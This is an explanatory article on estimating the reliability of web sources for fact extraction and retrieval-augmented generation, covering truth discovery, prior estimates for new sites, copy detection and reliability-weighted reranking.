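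The model scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers then checked by hand ten statements from each of 100 randomly chosen sites that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, only 20 of which had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films were in Hindi, and none failed because its facts were wrong. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness by the model's score.

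During the manual check, the researchers read the sites' "About us" pages only to learn what each site was about, so they could exclude sites whose correct facts had little to do with their main topic.

The method needs facts that a program can extract and compare, and 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five. Google partly addressed this by merging pages that had few facts with others from the same site. It left out copy detection because that was still too demanding to run on billions of pages. A site could also score well on birthplaces and nationalities while publishing slanted stories about elections, since few claims in such stories are simple enough to extract and compare this way.

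### When most sources are wrong

Truth discovery starts with a majority vote, so it can underrate sources that are right. Suppose five independent sites answer ten yes-or-no questions. Two answer all ten correctly, while the other three get four wrong because they share a popular misconception. The three sites win the first vote on those four questions. The algorithm then scores them at 100% and the two correct sites at 60%, the reverse of their true accuracy, and gives the correct sites less weight in the next round.

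Outside knowledge can fix this, but more rounds can't. If someone has checked three of the four disputed answers, the two correct sites agree with the system on nine questions out of ten, and the other three sites agree on seven. The correct sites then have a total weight of 2 × 2.20 ≈ 4.39, against 3 × 0.85 ≈ 2.54 for the others, so they also win the fourth question. If only two of the disputed answers had been checked, all five sites would score 80%, and the majority would still win the other two.

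The Google team had many accepted facts in Freebase, a public database. Using these to set the starting accuracies roughly halved the error of one version of their model in judging which statements were true, from 0.105 to 0.054. The gain could be smaller on other kinds of facts, because Freebase also supplied much of the answer key.

Requiring several independent reports before believing a claim has a similar drawback. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues assumed that half of all true claims came from a single source. A rule that required two apparently independent sources rejected all of those single-source claims. It still accepted 57% of the false claims that an attacker had spread through ten copies, because in those cases the detector missed at least one copy.

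### New sites and unfamiliar topics

A site that has answered three questions correctly shouldn't get a score of 100%. A common solution is to blend its record with a starting estimate:

estimated accuracy = (correct answers + *k* × starting estimate) ÷ (answers checked + *k*)

The number *k* is how many checked answers the starting estimate counts for. Suppose *k* is 10 and the starting estimate is 60%, the average accuracy of new sites of this kind. A site with three right answers out of three then gets an estimate of 69%, and one with 95 right out of 100 gets 92%. The starting estimate matters less as more answers are checked.

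Starting each new site at the average reliability for new sites keeps a system from trusting an unknown site too early, but it also underrates an honest one until somebody has checked enough of its articles. If dishonest owners keep abandoning exposed sites and opening new ones, that average will fall, and honest new sites will start lower. A system that knows who owns a new site can start from the record of the owner's other sites instead.

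The same formula can estimate a site's accuracy on a single topic, with the site's overall accuracy as the starting estimate. Suppose a local news network has been right on 195 of 200 gas prices and on 2 of 5 claims about elections. Its overall accuracy is 96%, and with *k* at 10, the estimate for elections is 77%. That is too high if accuracy on gas prices barely predicts accuracy on elections. With *k* at 2, the estimate would be 56%. Researchers could choose *k* by measuring how well sites' accuracy on one topic predicts their accuracy on another. Google's system could score a site separately for each kind of fact, such as nationality, but merged the scores when it had too few facts.

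### Adding reliability to retrieval

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval system that uses truth discovery. A language model answers each test question several times, each time using documents from a single source. The system groups answers with the same meaning and estimates each source's reliability from how often its answers agree with the weighted vote. When a user asks a question, the system uses the most reliable sources with relevant documents.

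In one example, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series and a third gave November 2017. The system estimated the reliability of the first two at 26% and 32% and the third at 89%, so the weighted vote correctly chose 2017. In simulations, the system consistently beat plain voting and ordinary retrieval. With 1,000 simulated sources, it answered 76.8% of questions correctly by consulting only four sources for each, compared with 78.0% by consulting all of them, and used about 1% of the resources. When it picked the four most reliable sources without checking their relevance, it answered only 68.9% correctly.

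Hwang and colleagues also used Google News to estimate the reliability of three real sources. Their estimates for two politicians were 17.5% and 53.9%, close to the 16.5% and 60.6% calculated from the verdicts of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account that posted breaking news, they estimated 66.0%, and the true figure was 73.8%. The politicians may have been an easy test, because fact-checkers had already written about their claims and Google News could have returned those articles. Hwang and colleagues say that the method has trouble with specialized topics, where there are few other sources to compare. It would also be slow to detect that a reliable account had been hacked.

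Language models now make the comparison step easier. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. With these labels, the method was about 93% accurate at detecting whether the documents conflicted. It counts the documents on each side without weighing their reliability, so a system that uses it would still have to supply the weights.

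Other recent systems adjust the ranking of pages instead. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a page's relevance by a reliability score. For example, a page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a page with a relevance of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.8, which scores 0.56. *ReliableRAG* (2026) has a model rate the credibility of each document from 0 to 10. The filter in AuthorityBench discards low-scoring pages altogether.

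Removing copies brings large gains because smaller models in particular tend to treat reprints as separate confirmations. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and had two small models decide which claims to accept. The models saw either every report of a claim or only one from each group of detected copies.

| Reports shown to the model | False claims accepted by phi4 | False claims accepted by Llama 3.2 |
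|---|---|---|
| All reports | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| One per group, when the rest were plain copies | 9% | 7% |
| One per group, when AI had reworded the copies | 14% | 9% |
| One per group, when AI had also added invented details | 34% | 25% |

The drawback was a drop in accepted true claims of 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama. Telling a model about the copying was less dependable. In a separate test, phi4 and Llama hardly responded to a note that three reports were reprints of one story. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted many claims from a single report without a note.

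A reliability score also has to reach the model in a way that a publisher can't imitate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a stated origin can change how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms that origin. If a system wrote "reliability: 95%" into the same text as the retrieved page, a publisher could add a similar line to its page. Software that ranks or removes pages before the model reads them avoids this problem.

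Estimating reliability doesn't help if no reliable source covers the question. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since a service can rely on sources it has chosen, but they won't answer every question. A system that searches the open web will keep finding sites it has almost no information about.

### The claim as one feature among many

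For such a site, any feature that distinguishes reliable sites from unreliable ones can help set the starting estimate, and an impartiality claim could be one. The system would learn the claim's likelihood ratio from sites whose articles people have checked. The claim's weight is the logarithm of that ratio, and the system would add it to the starting log odds along with the weights of other features.

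In the first set of invented sites, 60% were reliable and the claim had a likelihood ratio of 1.25. One owner then added 1,000 unreliable sites that all made the claim. The table shows what the system would learn before and after.

| | Before the network | After the network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sites that are reliable | 60% | 30% |
| Starting log odds | 0.41 | −0.85 |
| Weight of the claim | 0.22 | −0.51 |
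| Chance that a site making the claim is reliable | 65% | 21% |

A system that kept the old numbers would still give a site that claims to be impartial a 65% chance of being reliable. People don't have to decide in advance whether the claim is a good or bad sign, but they do have to keep checking new sites so that its weight stays current.

Checks of a site's reliability must be independent of the system's own scores. If the system lowered the scores of sites that claim to be impartial and then learned from those scores, it would treat them as evidence against the claim and lower them further. A developer could also limit how much the claim affects a score, so that publishers gain little by changing their wording between updates.

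The system should learn all the weights together, so that the claim's weight reflects only what it adds to the other features. Even then, the site's record would soon matter more than the claim. Suppose reliable sites get 95% of their stories right and unreliable ones 70%. Finding one story correct adds 0.31 to the log odds that the site is reliable, more than the 0.22 from the claim. Finding one story wrong subtracts 1.79, about eight times the weight of the claim.

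Burdisso and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether such features help. They combined their link-based scores with an older classifier that used a site's content, audience and other details, and called a site reliable only if both methods agreed. The combination found more of the unreliable sites. Its score on a measure that weights reliable and unreliable sites equally rose from 72.8 to 77.5 out of 100, but overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.3%. They didn't test impartiality claims separately, so the result shows only that features of this general kind can add useful information to link-based scores.

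The exact wording of an impartiality claim may be more useful than the claim itself. Copy detection starts with an estimate of how likely two sites are to depend on each other, and identical "About" text is a good reason to raise that estimate. If the Mercer Times and NE North Dakota News published the same story, their shared boilerplate would help a system count them as one source.
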